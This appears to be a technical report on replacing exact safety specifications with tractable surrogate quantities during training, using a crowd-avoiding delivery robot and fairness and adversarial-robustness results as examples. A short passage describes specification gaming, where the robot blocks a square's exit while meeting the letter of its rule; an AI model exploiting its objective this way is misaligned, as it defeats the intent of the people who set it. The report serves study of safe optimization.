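# Replacing safety specifications with tractable surrogates in optimization

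## What is a safety surrogate, and why is one used?

A safety surrogate is a quantity that developers optimize or limit when they train a machine-learning system, in place of the safety requirement they have in mind. The requirement is often easy to state, such as that a vehicle must never hit a pedestrian, or that a chatbot may give a harmful answer at most once in a thousand. But training consists of many small numerical corrections, and each one needs a quantity that is quick to compute and has a usable slope. A pass-or-fail requirement seldom has either property. Developers therefore choose a quantity that has both, such as the average distance a vehicle keeps from pedestrians or the score a second model assigns to an answer, and hope that a system that does well on it will also meet the requirement.

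Learning theorists make the same kind of substitution. A classifier's error rate is based on a count of mistakes, and common algorithms minimize a smoother "surrogate risk" instead. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) describes choosing a loss with a well-behaved derivative, then verifying that minimizing it also minimizes the error rate. This is simple to verify for convex losses, because the substitution works on every data distribution exactly when the loss is differentiable at zero and has a negative derivative there. But that result assumes the algorithm can choose any function, and a network of fixed size can represent only some functions.

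### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a town center and must never enter a crowded area. Its *policy* is the rule that turns sensor readings into a probability for each available action. This rule is a neural network with adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. Training aims to increase the *objective* J(θ), such as the expected number of parcels delivered per trip. An *optimizer* is the procedure that adjusts θ to raise J. Most optimizers rely on the *gradient*, which lists how fast J changes as each parameter changes slightly.

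The ban on crowds is a *constraint*, a condition the policy must meet no matter how many parcels are at stake. The policies that meet a constraint make up its *feasible set*, and the training problem is to find the policy in that set with the highest J. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this form of the problem for systems that learn by trial and error, and compares seven ways of writing the constraint.

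The ban needs exact wording before anyone can test a robot against it. "Crowded" might mean more than four people in a map cell two meters square, and "enter" might mean that any part of the robot overlaps such a cell. The result is a *specification*, a precise statement that a robot either meets or fails. Here the specification is V(θ) = 0, where V(θ) is the violation rate, the fraction of trips with at least one overlap. For training, the developers might replace this specification with a limit of 0.01 on a surrogate, the average number of time steps per trip that the robot spends in crowded cells.

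### Three gaps

Between what the town wants and what the robot does, things can go wrong in the writing, in the substitution and in the training.

The writing gap is the difference between the intended requirement and the specification. The wording above allows a robot to park across the only exit of a packed square, because the robot never overlaps a crowded cell. It also counts a violation when five people gather around a robot that is standing still. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behavior that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as the robot blocking the exit does.

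The surrogate gap is the difference between the specification and the surrogate. For example, a robot that spends one time step in a crowd every 200 trips averages 0.005 crowded steps per trip. It stays within the surrogate's limit of 0.01 but still violates the specification.

The training gap is the difference between what the surrogate requires and what training achieves. A common method multiplies the constraint's penalty by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which it raises while the system violates the constraint and lowers when there is room to spare. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, point out that for models such as neural networks this procedure may oscillate between different solutions and never settle. The robot would alternate between cutting through the square and avoiding half the town. Sampling noise can also cause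 a training gap. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, derive an update for language models that keeps a safety constraint satisfied, but the guarantee holds only for exact values of the constraint and its gradient. Training estimates both from small random batches, and the estimates can be wrong enough to allow violations. To compensate, the update enforces a slightly stricter limit than the surrogate requires. Errors in different gaps can thus offset each other, as when a strict surrogate makes up for imprecise training.

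*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) divides the subject differently. It adds two levels of specification to an earlier scheme of three (ideal, design and revealed).

| Level | Meaning in Krakovna and Kumar's scheme | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | A perfect description of the designer's wishes | Do not endanger or hinder people in crowds |
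| Model | The best approximation within a chosen formalism | The best cost function anyone could write over map cells and time steps |
| Design | The stated objective of the system | Parcels delivered, with a limit on average time steps in crowded cells |
| Implementation | The version that a computer can execute | The same, as computed by the simulator and its people counter |
| Revealed | The objective recovered from behavior | Whatever the trained robot turns out to pursue or avoid on the street |

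The ideal specification corresponds to the intended requirement. The surrogate belongs to the design specification, and the surrogate's running code is the implementation specification. The written yes-or-no requirement has no level of its own but falls somewhere between the ideal and design specifications, so the difference between those two combines the writing gap and the surrogate gap. The difference between the design and revealed specifications includes the training gap, software faults, and behavior under conditions that training never covered.

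In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) illustrate the three-level version with a robot that has to move a mug without breaking it or anything else. Their example design specification rewards the robot for keeping some distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or misplacing the mug, but has no term that measures breakage.

The rest of this report is mainly about the surrogate gap. Mathematics can treat this gap most fully because the specification and its surrogate are both exact, so one can ask which systems satisfy each. The writing gap still limits what closing the surrogate gap can achieve. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes systems with three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks one against the other. Any resulting proof covers only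 the specification as written and the world as modeled. If the specification permits a robot to block the exit, a valid proof can certify a robot that does so. Better optimization does not solve this problem either, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that optimizing a defective criterion more reliably can reinforce the defect.

### Conservative, permissive and mixed surrogates

Let F and S be the feasible sets of the specification and the surrogate, respectively. The surrogate gap, as a set, consists of the systems in exactly one of F and S.

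A surrogate is *conservative* if S lies inside F, so that meeting the surrogate guarantees the specification. Wachi and colleagues define a "conservative approximation" by the same inclusion. For the robot, "Stay three meters away from every crowded cell" is conservative. A conservative surrogate leaves fewer options. If the depot opens onto a narrow street beside the market, perhaps no policy can both keep three meters away and deliver anything. A surrogate is *permissive* if S contains all of F plus some policies that violate the specification. The limit of 0.01 crowded time steps is permissive because every robot that never enters a crowd has an average of zero and passes, but some robots that occasionally enter one also pass.

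Many surrogates are too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Suppose the developers use a microphone and forbid the robot to enter any place louder than 65 decibels. The rule keeps the robot out of an empty street with roadworks but lets it drive through a silent vigil. Cotter and colleagues warn that when developers replace a yes-or-no constraint with a differentiable one, the solution may over-constrain the model or fail the original constraint.

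Whether a surrogate is permissive or conservative depends on the specification. Suppose the town relaxes its demand and accepts entries into crowds on up to 1 percent of trips. The probability that a trip contains at least one crowded time step is never larger than the expected number of such steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate two of their formulations. The limit of 0.01 on the average number of crowded steps per trip, which is permissive for "never," is therefore conservative for "at most 1 percent." It also rules out some behavior that the new specification allows. A robot that enters a crowd on one trip in 200 and stays for ten time steps has a violation rate of only 0.5 percent, but it averages 0.05 crowded steps per trip, five times the surrogate's limit.

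*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) gives a conservative surrogate that is simple enough to check by hand. The agent always takes its most probable action, and the specification requires that action to be safe in every state where some action is unsafe. The most probable action changes in jumps, so the specification has no useful gradient. The surrogate instead requires the total probability of the safe actions to exceed k/(k+1), where k is the number of safe actions in that state. If a robot can safely stop, turn left or turn right, but going forward would take it into a crowd, then k = 3 and the threshold is 0.75. Above the threshold, going forward has a probability below 0.25 and at least one safe action has a probability above 0.25, so the robot's most probable action is safe.

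When the total probability of the safe actions is below the threshold, the surrogate doesn't show whether the robot will act safely. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10, they total 0.65, which leaves 0.35 for forward, and the robot stops. If their probabilities are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, the total is the same, but forward is now the most probable action and the robot drives into the crowd. The guarantee also holds only if the robot takes its most probable action. A robot that picks actions at random according to their probabilities could pass the test and still go forward nearly a quarter of the times it reached that state.

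The number of violators in S is by itself a poor guide to how much harm to expect. If the shortest route runs through the square, the policies with the highest J among those the surrogate admits may be the ones that violate the specification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches, a pattern usually called Goodhart's law.

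### Why developers substitute

The most familiar reason to use a surrogate is that the original specification has no useful slope for an optimizer to follow. Suppose a single parameter sets how far a robot steers to one side, and the edge of a crowd is two meters away. The violation count is 1 for every setting below two meters and 0 for every setting above. The slope is zero at both 0.1 and 1.9 meters, so the gradient doesn't distinguish a setting that is nearly good enough from one that is far off. At exactly two meters, the slope is undefined. Averaging over a thousand recorded crowds replaces the single step with many smaller ones, but the result is still flat almost everywhere. Cotter and colleagues encounter this problem with what they call rate constraints, such as requiring a classifier to label at least 80 percent of examples positive.

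A common fix is to replace the count with a majorizer, a function that has a slope and is never below the count. Entesari and Fazlyab use one to limit how often fine-tuning damages a language model's safe answers. They measure the damage to each answer as the rise in the model's loss on it, count a rise above 0.1 as a violation, and allow violations on at most 5 percent of the safety examples. In their main experiments, they replace the yes-or-no count with a ramp that reaches 1 when the rise is 0.1, so a rise of 0.05 counts as half a violation and a rise of 0.2 as two. The ramp has a slope wherever there is damage to repair, and because it is never below the true count, a model that meets the limit on the ramp also meets the limit on the count over those examples. But the ramp also excludes some acceptable models. If one answer in a hundred has a rise of 1.0 and the rest are unchanged, the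 violation rate is only 1 percent, but the average of the ramp is 10 percent, which exceeds the limit.

A non-differentiable cost does not always have to be replaced. Policy-gradient methods, a large family in reinforcement learning, can use a yes-or-no cost directly. Wachi and colleagues note that a ban on unsafe states becomes an ordinary cost constraint once the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Well-known algorithms such as constrained policy optimization are built on constraints of that form. Policy-gradient methods run the policy, record the cost of each episode, and make the actions that preceded high costs less probable. They differentiate only the probability of the actions. Suppose the robot takes the route through the square with probability p, and the square is crowded half the time. Each trip costs either 0 or 1, but the expected cost is p/2, which has a slope of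 one half everywhere. The random choice of actions provides the smoothing. Entesari and Fazlyab score a model on fixed answers, where the model makes no random choice, so they need the ramp.

Random choice does not help when violations are too rare to turn up. Suppose the robot enters a crowd on one trip in 100,000. A batch of 1,000 trips then contains no violation with probability (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 99 percent, and in those batches a yes-or-no cost contributes nothing to the update. In the remaining 1 percent, the batch usually contains one violation and suggests a rate of one in a thousand, a hundred times too high. The developers would need about 300,000 trips for a 95 percent chance of seeing a single entry. Yet a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a month would produce about one entry a month. (Requirements that range over unlimited time raise a harder version of the problem, since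 no finite amount of data settles them.)

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful language model outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling is computationally infeasible. Its method writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For the robot, that could mean estimating how often it comes within 20 meters of a crowd, then how often it comes within 10 meters given that it has come within 20, and so on for shorter distances. Five such steps with a probability of one tenth each give one in 100,000, and each step is common enough to measure. The method needs a graded score to define the steps, which in this case is distance. A developer who trains on that distance directly has a surrogate that provides information from nearly every trip.

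*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two other approaches on small transformer models. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output, and the other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal output scores and extrapolates into the tail. The search did better, and both beat plain sampling. The paper also explains how training could minimize such an estimate directly. This generalizes adversarial training, which searches for inputs that trigger bad behavior and trains the model on them. The estimate would then be the surrogate, including any errors the estimator makes.

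Instead of sampling, one could try to prove that no violation exists. For the robot's network, this means deciding whether any sensor reading that shows a crowd directly ahead leads to the command "forward." In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied such questions for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. They argued that the problem is NP-complete. If a violation exists, it has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, but no known method finds violations quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known.

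The difficulty comes from the units' on-off behavior. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the whole network is linear, and we can answer the question quickly with standard linear programming. Three units give at most eight patterns to check. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested their solver have 300 units each, which give at most 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns.

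*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) identifies and repairs mistakes in the original proof. The hardness half of the proof translates a logic puzzle into a network, so any method for checking networks would also solve the puzzle. The translation needs a component that accepts only the inputs 0 and 1, standing for false and true, but the original component let other values through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one layer and a single output, but becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) presents hardness for ReLU networks as a standard theorem.

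NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to check. Katz and colleagues were able to prove properties of the aircraft networks because their solver could ignore many of the units during its search. They proved, for instance, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. But training changes the network thousands of times, and an exact check after each change takes far more computation than one check at the end. Developers therefore use *sound bounds*, quick calculations that give a range guaranteed to cover every value the network can produce on the given inputs. Anisimov and colleagues use one that takes a single pass through the network and becomes looser as the network gets deeper. A constraint built on a sound bound is conservative because if the worst value in the range is acceptable, the real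 values are too.

Some requirements have no formula. The town may want a robot that does not unsettle people, and a company may want a chatbot that gives no harmful answers. Rudner and Toner observe that the nuances of such intentions are hard to express mathematically, and describe how human feedback can substitute for a formula. In one experiment, people compared pairs of videos of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of these judgements, without a written definition of one.

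A safety specification can be exact but slow to check. It might require that a panel of trained reviewers, after reading ten thousand of a chatbot's answers, mark at most ten as harmful. Every chatbot either passes or fails, but each verdict takes the reviewers days of work. The usual surrogate is a cost model, a second network that developers train on past human labels to score how harmful an answer is. It returns a score in a fraction of a second and has a gradient. However, it can give a high score to a harmless answer about medication or a low score to a harmful answer in unfamiliar phrasing. Because the reviewers' judgement has no formula, nobody can prove that every chatbot the cost model accepts would also satisfy the panel, so developers can only compare the two on samples.

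## When does meeting the surrogate guarantee the original requirement?

Suppose the town decides to tolerate brief entries into crowds. The cost Z of a trip is now the number of minutes the robot spends in crowded cells, and Z may exceed one minute on at most 5 percent of trips. The specification is P(Z > τ) ≤ α, where the threshold τ is 1 and the tolerated violation rate α is 0.05. A limit on the probability that a quantity exceeds a threshold is a *chance constraint*. Developers can replace it with a limit on the mean of Z, on Z in the worst trips, or on the average of some function of Z that has a usable slope. For each replacement, they can work out whether a robot could meet the new limit and still break the chance constraint.

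### Limits on the mean

The simplest guarantee comes from Markov's inequality. If no cost is negative, each violating trip adds more than τ to the total and every other trip adds at least zero. The mean cost E[Z] is therefore at least τ times the violation rate, so the violation rate is at most E[Z]/τ. A robot meets the specification if its mean cost is at most ατ, which here is 0.05 minutes (three seconds) per trip.

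A looser limit on the mean gives a weaker guarantee. If the developers allow a mean of 0.1 minutes, Markov's inequality caps the violation rate at 10 percent, and a robot can come close to that rate. If 9 trips in 100 have a cost of 1.1 minutes and the rest have a cost of zero, the mean is 0.099 minutes, but 9 percent of trips exceed the threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab prove in general that, for a mean limit μ and any violation rate below μ/τ, a cost can stay within the limit and still exceed the threshold τ at that rate. They construct a cost that is slightly above τ in that share of cases and zero in the others.

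They conclude that controlling the mean does not imply reliability. That is true of a mean limit chosen without regard to α, but their proposition assumes that μ is larger than ατ, which excludes the limits tight enough for Markov's inequality to guarantee reliability. However, those tight limits also reject behavior that meets the specification. A robot that spends 54 seconds in crowds on every trip never violates the specification, yet its mean cost is 18 times the limit.

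When costs can be negative, a limit on the mean does not limit how often trips exceed the threshold. The developers might compare each trip with the previous model of robot, so that Z is the extra time in crowds and a negative cost is an improvement. If 90 trips in 100 cost 2 minutes and the other ten cost −18, the mean is zero and 90 percent of trips exceed the threshold. Larger savings on those ten trips could lower the mean to any level without changing the violation rate. Entesari and Fazlyab's measure of damage can also be negative, because it is the change in a model's loss, which falls wherever fine-tuning makes a safe answer more likely. Their proposition assumes non-negative costs, so an average of these changes controls even less than the proposition suggests.

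One fix is to count every negative cost as zero, so that Markov's inequality applies again. If costs never fall below a known value −B, another is to add B to every cost, which makes them all non-negative. The violation rate is then at most (E[Z] + B)/(τ + B). With B = 18, τ = 1 and a mean of zero, this bound is 18/19, or about 95 percent, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

### Limits on the tail

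*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst α share of cases, here the worst 5 percent of trips. If more than 5 percent of trips have a cost over a minute, every trip in the worst 5 percent does, so their average is over a minute too. A CVaR of at most τ therefore guarantees the chance constraint, even if costs can be negative. For non-negative costs, this limit is never stricter than the one from Markov's inequality, because the total cost of the worst trips cannot exceed the total cost of all trips. The robot that spends 54 seconds in crowds on every trip meets the CVaR limit, since its CVaR is 0.9 minutes.

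The surrogate still rejects some robots that meet the specification. For example, a robot that avoids crowds on 99 trips and gets stuck in one for ten minutes on the hundredth has a violation rate of 1 percent, well within the limit. On its five worst trips, it was stuck for 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 minutes, so its CVaR is 2, twice what the surrogate allows.

Limiting the average of a majorizer to α also guarantees the chance constraint, because a majorizer is never below the violation count. The ramp (or hinge) majorizer is max(0, 1 + β(Z − τ)), where β is its slope. With β = 1 and τ = 1, it equals Z for every non-negative cost, so its average for the stuck robot is 0.10 and the robot fails the limit. More generally, a ramp with slope 1/τ gives the same limit as Markov's inequality, with negative costs counted as zero.

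The ramp in Entesari and Fazlyab's main experiments is an example. It equals ten times the damage to an answer, or zero if the answer improved, so keeping its average below 0.05 is the same as keeping the average damage below 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. Their surrogate therefore still limits a mean. Unlike the averages they criticize, it does not let gains on some answers offset damage to others, and it takes its limit from τ and α.

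A steeper ramp ignores more of the costs below the threshold but charges more for those above it. At slope 10 the robot with 54-second entries averages zero and passes, while the stuck robot's average rises to 0.91. CVaR amounts to choosing the best slope for each system. A ramp with slope β starts to rise at t = τ − 1/β, and its average is E[max(Z − t, 0)]/(τ − t). Requiring this to be at most α is the same as requiring

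t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/α ≤ τ.

The CVaR is the smallest value of the left side over all t. So, apart from borderline cases, a system meets the CVaR limit exactly when it passes under at least one ramp. For the stuck robot, the best slope is 1, and no other slope brings its average below 0.10.

The exponential majorizer, exp(β(Z − τ)), is smooth, whereas the ramp has a kink. It is also stricter than a ramp with the same β, since eˣ is never below 1 + x. For a robot that never enters a crowd, the majorizer averages e^(−β), so even this perfect robot fails the surrogate limit when β is below about 3. Entesari and Fazlyab show that a limit on this majorizer is equivalent to a limit on *entropic risk*, the logarithm of the average of exp(βX) divided by β, where X is the amount by which the cost exceeds the threshold. Rare large costs dominate this measure.

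The table applies each surrogate to three robots, over 100 trips each.

| Quantity and limit | 99 trips cost 0, one costs 10 | 92 trips cost 0, eight cost 1.01 | All trips cost 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate ≤ 0.05 (the specification) | 0.01, pass | 0.08, fail | 0, pass |
| Mean, or ramp of slope 1, ≤ 0.05 | 0.10, fail | 0.081, fail | 0.90, fail |
| CVaR ≤ 1 | 2, fail | 1.01, fail | 0.9, pass |
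| Ramp of slope 10 ≤ 0.05 | 0.91, fail | 0.088, fail | 0, pass |
| Exponential with β = 3 ≤ 0.05 | over 5 billion, fail | 0.13, fail | 0.74, fail |
| Sigmoid of slope 10 ≤ 0.05 | 0.010, pass | 0.042, pass | 0.27, fail |
| Twice that sigmoid ≤ 0.05 | 0.020, pass | 0.084, fail | 0.54, fail |

The mean, CVaR, the ramps and the exponential all reject the stuck robot because their values keep increasing past the threshold, so one long trip can use up the allowance for a hundred trips. The specification counts a ten-minute entry and a 61-second entry alike. If the town would find the ten-minute entry far worse, the specification misstates what the town wants, and the surrogate's extra strictness partly corrects for that.

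A sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−10(Z − 1))), levels off at 1, so it accepts the stuck robot. But it counts a trip just over the threshold as only about half a violation. Eight trips of 1.01 minutes bring the average to 0.042, so the sigmoid accepts a robot with a violation rate of 8 percent. It also rejects the robot that always stays at 54 seconds. The sigmoid is therefore a mixed surrogate.

The sigmoid counts every violation as at least half, so a sigmoid average of at most α guarantees a violation rate of at most 2α, here 10 percent. Doubling the sigmoid or halving the limit makes it a conservative surrogate that still accepts the stuck robot, but the training signal is poor. At ten minutes, the doubled sigmoid has a slope of less than 10⁻³⁷, while the ramp has its full slope, so the sigmoid gives the optimizer almost no signal to shorten the trip that most needs shortening.

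All these guarantees apply only to the cases included in the average. If the developers average a ramp over 5,000 recorded trips, meeting the limit bounds the violation rate on those trips, but bounding the rate on new trips requires a separate statistical argument.

### Evidence from fairness constraints

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have compared the limit they set with the rate they obtain, because their specifications are also about rates. *Demographic parity* requires a classifier, such as one that screens loan applicants, to accept the same share of each of two groups. The classifier gives each applicant a score and accepts those who score above zero. The acceptance rate is the average of a yes-or-no function of the score, and developers replace that function with another function of the score.

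The oldest surrogate is a linear relaxation that uses the score itself, so the constraint limits the difference between the two groups' average scores. A popular alternative limits the covariance between score and group membership, which is that difference multiplied by a constant.

Groups with equal average scores can have very unequal acceptance rates. If everyone in the first group scores 0.1, the classifier accepts them all. If one person in ten in the second group scores 10 and the others score −1, the average is again 0.1, but the classifier accepts only 10 percent of the group. The linear surrogate therefore measures no disparity, although the acceptance rates differ by 90 percentage points.

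Using a majorizer, a surrogate that is never below the original function, does not fix this. The ramp max(0, score + 1) is never below the acceptance count, but in this example it averages 1.1 in both groups, so it also shows no disparity. Demographic parity concerns the difference between two rates, and when a surrogate overstates both, the errors can cancel. A guarantee would need an upper bound on the higher rate and a lower bound on the lower rate.

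In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) report that Lohaus and colleagues (2020) found a model can satisfy such relaxations and still be unfair. They run a similar test on a small synthetic dataset with two features and plot the real disparity of every linear classifier next to the value of each relaxation. The wrong classifiers appear fair under both the linear relaxation and another that uses min(0, score). A relaxation based on the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(c · max(0, score)), matches the real disparity much better. A larger c brings it closer to the yes-or-no function but worsens the gradient, and the gradient is zero for every rejected applicant whatever the value of c.

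Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, measured the disparity that remains on real data after training with a fairness surrogate. They trained linear classifiers to predict high income, the response to a bank's marketing, and criminal reoffending. With no fairness term, acceptance rates differed between groups by 18, 19 and 28 percentage points. A penalty on the linear surrogate reduced the differences to 6.0, 3.7 and 3.9 points. A sigmoid surrogate, whose slope they tuned on separate data, reduced them to 2.9, 1.4 and 3.0 points, with accuracy within one point of the linear version's.

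They attribute much of the gap to applicants far from the decision boundary. In the income and reoffending data, more than 5 percent of people had such extreme scores, almost all on the accepted side, like the person who scores 10 in the example above. A linear surrogate gives these people a lot of weight, while a sigmoid counts each of them as at most 1.

The evidence for the sigmoid is uneven. On the marketing data, results varied between runs by 3 to 4 points, more than the difference between the two surrogates. The experiments also used penalties instead of hard limits, so some of the remaining disparity may come from the penalty weight rather than the shape of the surrogate.

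A surrogate that ranges from 0 to 1 can give a guarantee if every applicant is far enough from the decision boundary. Suppose the surrogate is within γ of 0 for everyone the classifier rejects and within γ of 1 for everyone it accepts, and the two groups' average surrogate values differ by at most ε. Each group's average is then within γ of its acceptance rate, so the acceptance rates differ by at most ε + 2γ.

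Yao and colleagues state a smaller bound, ε/2 + γ, and Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, state ε + γ. Neither bound holds for a surrogate that ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose γ = 0.2 and the surrogate is 0.2 for everyone in one group, all of whom the classifier rejects. In the other group, the surrogate is 0.8 for a quarter of the people, whom the classifier accepts, and practically zero for the rest. Both groups average 0.2, so ε is practically zero and both formulas give a maximum disparity of 20 points, but the real disparity is 25 points. Yao and colleagues' formula holds for surrogates that range symmetrically from −1 to 1. The proof by Khatti and colleagues stretches the surrogate to that range, which doubles its distance from the extremes, but doesn't double γ to match.

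Even the corrected bound depends on γ, which the constraint does not control. A model can meet the limit on ε while many applicants are near the boundary, where the sigmoid is close to one half and γ is large. Yao and colleagues also prove a version that exempts a given number of applicants from the condition, but it adds a term to the bound. For a fixed total number of people, this term is smallest when the two groups are the same size.

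Khatti and colleagues tested how closely the requested and achieved limits agree. Their specification requires each group's acceptance rate to be at least a fraction δ of the other's. US employment law uses a "four-fifths rule" of this kind, with δ = 0.8. They trained a neural network on the income data and a linear model on law-school records, with hard constraints on the surrogate for a range of δ values. They then computed the acceptance-rate ratio of each model's actual decisions.

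The achieved ratio fell far short of the requested one with an ordinary sigmoid. The models almost reached the requested ratio with a "smoothed step", a rounded version of a function that climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1. When the researchers multiplied the distance to the cutoff by 50 inside either function, the two ratios agreed closely.

The ordinary sigmoid probably did so badly because the models' last layer produces a number between 0 and 1. With a cutoff of one half, every applicant's score is within one half of the cutoff, and over that range an unscaled sigmoid only varies from 0.38 to 0.62. Even if a model accepted everyone in one group and nobody in the other, the surrogate's ratio would be at least 0.38/0.62, or about 0.61, so requiring a ratio of at least 0.6 would have no effect.

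How far developers can sharpen a surrogate depends on the optimizer. Yao and colleagues warn that a very steep sigmoid weakens the gradient and makes training harder. Khatti and colleagues found no such difficulty at a factor of 50, but they used an optimizer designed for constrained problems and, in their main experiments, computed each gradient from the full dataset. A steep sigmoid may cause more trouble when training a large model on small batches.

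A tight surrogate can also expose faults in the specification. When Khatti and colleagues imposed two fairness conditions at once on the income data, accuracy fell to 75.7 percent. A model that rejects everyone would be 75.6 percent accurate and would satisfy any required ratio of acceptance rates, since both rates are zero.

### Calibration

A surrogate can also be a loss that training minimizes without requiring it to meet a set limit. Such a surrogate is *calibrated* if, at every input, the expected true loss approaches its minimum whenever the surrogate's expected value does. It is *consistent* if the same holds when both losses are averaged over the whole data distribution.

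For ordinary classification, the common convex losses pass this test, but their guarantees differ when the loss is still above its minimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives the standard formula, which bounds the excess error rate in terms of the excess surrogate loss, where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. The margin m is the score multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1, so a positive margin means a correct answer. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), the excess error is at most the excess loss. For the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), the bound grows roughly as the square root of the excess loss. An excess logistic loss of 0.005 is therefore compatible with an excess error of about 0.1, so a model that looks almost fully trained may still make many avoidable mistakes.

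Calibration fails for adversarially robust classification, a requirement closer to safety. An attacker may move each input by up to a distance r before the classifier sees it, and the true loss is 1 if any such move produces a wrong answer. For a linear classifier with weights of length one, the loss is 1 exactly when the margin is at most r. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) proved in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that no convex function of the margin is calibrated for this loss.

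The proof uses an input whose label is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With a score of a, the expected surrogate loss is the average of φ(a) and φ(−a), where φ is the surrogate. If φ is convex, this average is lowest at a = 0. But a score of zero is the worst choice under attack, because the attacker can produce a wrong answer whichever label is correct, so the expected true loss is 1. Any score further than r from zero would be right half the time, for an expected true loss of one half. The average logistic loss is lower at the worse score, at 0.693 for a score of 0 and 0.724 for a score of 0.5. The average hinge loss is 1 at both, so minimizing it does not rule out the worse score.

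Non-convex losses can avoid the problem by penalizing scores near zero. An ordinary sigmoid loss doesn't, because φ(a) + φ(−a) equals 1 for every a. Shifting it sideways, so that it demands a larger margin, makes this sum highest near zero, and Bao and colleagues prove that the shifted sigmoid is calibrated. Using artificial data, they also compared the best linear classifiers under a shifted hinge loss and a shifted ramp loss, which levels off at 1, unlike the majorizer above. The hinge loss gave the lower ordinary error, but it left 10.4 percent of points close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed, compared with 1.2 percent for the ramp loss.

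On real images of handwritten digits, the advantage of calibrated losses depended on the task. In telling 0 from 1, the robust error was 3.4 percent with the ramp loss, 8.7 percent with the hinge loss and 32.1 percent with the logistic loss. In telling 0 from 5, the ramp and hinge losses tied at 23.3 percent, and the calibrated sigmoid did worst, at 34.0 percent. Calibration describes what happens at the surrogate's minimum, which may be hard to reach when the loss is non-convex.

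The impossibility result also depends on inputs for which both labels are almost equally likely. Bao and colleagues show that the hinge loss is calibrated if, for every input, one label is more likely than the other by at least some fixed amount. The logistic loss is also calibrated if that amount is large enough. For r = 0.1, the more likely label must have a probability above about 52.5 percent at every input. A safety requirement on which human judges regularly split evenly would not meet this condition.

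Bao and colleagues later corrected their paper, which had used a wrong definition of calibration and claimed that calibration always implies consistency. The main results still hold, but the consistency claim does not, because even a calibrated loss may not be consistent when training can only choose among linear classifiers.

Other researchers showed that the negative result also holds beyond linear classifiers. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) extended it to generalized linear models and to functions built from ReLUs. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) covered neural networks and convex losses evaluated at the worst perturbation of each input, which adversarial training minimizes in practice. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) also ruled out the unshifted sigmoid and ramp losses.

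More recent work examines how often the failure matters. In the standard counterexample, both labels are spread evenly over the same ball of radius r. Always answering +1 gives a robust error of one half, which is the best possible. Another classifier has a tiny positive score everywhere except at the exact center, where its score is tiny and negative. The attacker can move any input labeled +1 to the center, and the classifier gets inputs labeled −1 wrong without any attack, so its robust error is 1. Yet a convex surrogate approaches its minimum as the scores shrink toward zero.

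In this example, always answering −1 is as good as always answering +1, and such ties are what make convex surrogates fail. Frank (2024) proved in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, under reasonable assumptions about the data, a convex surrogate is consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique in a certain sense. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* therefore calls the failures atypical, and adds bounds on how fast the robust error approaches its minimum. For a loss that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and is flat on either side, the excess robust error is at most twice the excess surrogate loss, whatever the data. For convex losses, the bound depends on the data distribution, which developers rarely know.

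A surrogate can be conservative or calibrated without being both. With r = 0.1, the shifted hinge loss max(0, 1.5 − m) is at least 1 wherever an attack succeeds, so its average is never below the robust error rate, and any upper limit on that average also applies to the error rate. However, minimizing this loss may not minimize robust error. The shifted sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(m − 0.5)) is calibrated, but it assigns a loss of only 0.60 to an answer whose margin m is just small enough for an attacker to overturn it. A classifier with that margin on every input would have a robust error of 100 percent and an average surrogate loss of 0.60.

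## What is lost when reinforcement learning limits average cost?

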